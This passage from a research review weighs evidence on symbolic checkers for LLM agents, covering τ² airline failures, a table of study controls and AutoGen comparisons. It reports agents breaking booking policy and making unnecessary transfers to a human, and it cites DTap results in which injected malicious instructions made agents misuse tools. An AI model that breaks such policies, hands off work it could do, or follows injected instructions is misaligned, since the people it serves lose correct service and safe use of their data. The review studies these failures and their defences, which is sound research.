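Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (2026), argues from the failures of a strong model that agents need symbolic components. Winikoff first gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a short set of priorities for a rescue drone. Across six situations the two models made only one mistake between them. The τ² airline tasks were harder. Winikoff read 50 runs by a preview version of Qwen3-Max and found seven failures:

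- Three were policy errors.
- Two were unnecessary transfers to a human.
- In one, the agent apparently cancelled three flights instead of two.
- In one, the agent seemed to be right and the benchmark wrong.

Simple checks could easily have prevented two of the three policy errors, though Winikoff concludes this of all three. In one, the agent cancelled a booking made more than 24 hours earlier because it compared the dates but not the times. In another, it changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids. In the third, the agent didn't cancel a business-class flight that it should have, an error that a checker that only rejects calls can't fix.

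Blocking those two calls would have raised success from 43 to at most 45 of the 50 runs. Winikoff didn't build a checker, but this estimate is close to the two points that Hong and colleagues measured with GPT-5. The 50 runs also had a higher success rate than the model's overall 71%, which implies about 58 failures in 200 runs. About 51 of those failures are therefore in the 150 runs that Winikoff didn't read.

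Better models may make these mistakes less often, and scores have risen. When Winikoff wrote, the best airline score was 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 98% in telecom. An unofficial comparison page, ai-router.triadasite.ru's *tau2 bench airline*, lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.2%. On the original retail tasks, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August with 91.9%, compared with Thinker's 82.6% using GPT-4o. Both pages are secondary sources, and Thinker was tested on slightly different tasks. More reliable figures are hard to find, partly because evaluators have moved on to other tests. The nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* don't include a τ benchmark.

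Tests of symbolic checkers on recent models are also scarce. Sankar and colleagues' study from November 2026 is one of the newest, but its largest model has only 27 billion parameters. The checker didn't improve task success overall. Model size mattered much more. Without the checker, success rose from 48.9% with the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% with the 9-billion-parameter one. So the reply is largely right if the goal is to complete more tasks.

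Sankar and colleagues also ran DTap, a collection of attacks in which malicious instructions try to make an agent misuse its tools. Without the checker, the larger Qwen3.5 models did worse. Direct attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases with the smallest model and 74.4% with the 9-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a more capable agent is also better at carrying out harmful instructions. The newer 27-billion-parameter model did better, at 40.3%. With the checker, the rate was between 3% and 11% for all five models.

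That protection reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the checker let the agents read data but not change it. The telecom tasks are a fairer test, since they rarely need changes. On those tasks, the checker cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. The checker can't stop an attack that works through the agent's reply alone, such as one that produces bad medical advice.

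Hong and colleagues give another reason to keep the checks. A company that could leak a patient database needs to know whether an action is impossible, which it can't learn from a lower average error rate.

### Comparisons with AutoGen

No published experiment appears to compare AutoGen itself with an agent that has a symbolic checker. Most recent papers on checkers at most cite AutoGen, or compare their system with a planner–executor baseline that the researchers built themselves. Xu and colleagues compared VERIMAP with a baseline of this kind. Dang and colleagues mention AutoGen as related work but ran three other controllers. Wu and colleagues write that Thinker's tools have a similar effect to a multi-agent design, but they didn't run one.

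The closest evidence is indirect. The AutoGen team removed a coded rule check in its chess demonstration, but this was a single example. Cemri and colleagues worked with AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, and Chen and colleagues built SG2 on AutoGen, but neither study tested the effect of adding a symbolic checker.

If a home-made planner–executor baseline loses, that is weak evidence about AutoGen, which can also run code, return error messages and bring in a person. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework, so a more useful experiment would run the same Agent Framework team with and without middleware that blocks bad calls.

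### Which studies have which controls

Of the studies in the table, only the one by Stechly and colleagues keeps the model the same, matches the budget and includes a test without the checker, but its puzzles involve no tool calls. "Checker removed alone" means the researchers took away the checker's verdicts and changed nothing else important.

| Study | Same model | Matched budget | Checker removed alone | Type of checker | Outcome |
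|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, puzzles | Yes | Yes, 15 answers | Yes, replaced by a vote | Both, tested separately | Puzzles solved |
| Winston and colleagues, airline policy | Yes for the agent, but GPT-4o also reads the facts | No | Yes | Symbolic | Invalid changes, task success |
| Hong and colleagues, three policies | Yes, with two models on airline tasks | No | Nearly, but some tools gain an argument | Symbolic | Violations, task success |
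| Sankar and colleagues, Lean checker | Yes | No | Yes | Symbolic | Forbidden calls, task success |
| Rezaeian and colleagues, plan check | Yes | No | Yes | Model | Executability, task success |
| Xu and colleagues, VERIMAP | Yes among planning systems, no against ReAct | No | No, the plans change too | Both, mixed | Task success |
| Kim and colleagues, agent teams | Yes | Intended, but total tokens seem to differ | No | Model | Task success |
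| Jin and colleagues, HEART | Yes in the ablation | No | No, the retries go too | Model | Task success |
| Wu and colleagues, Thinker | Yes for the main loop | Not reported | No, instructions and tools change too | Symbolic | Task success |
| Dang and colleagues, OpenTools | Yes | Not reported | Not tested | Verifier in one controller only | Accuracy |
| Ghugarkar and colleagues, MAVEN | Yes on MAVEN-Bench | Not reported | No | Unclear | Accuracy as graded by a model |
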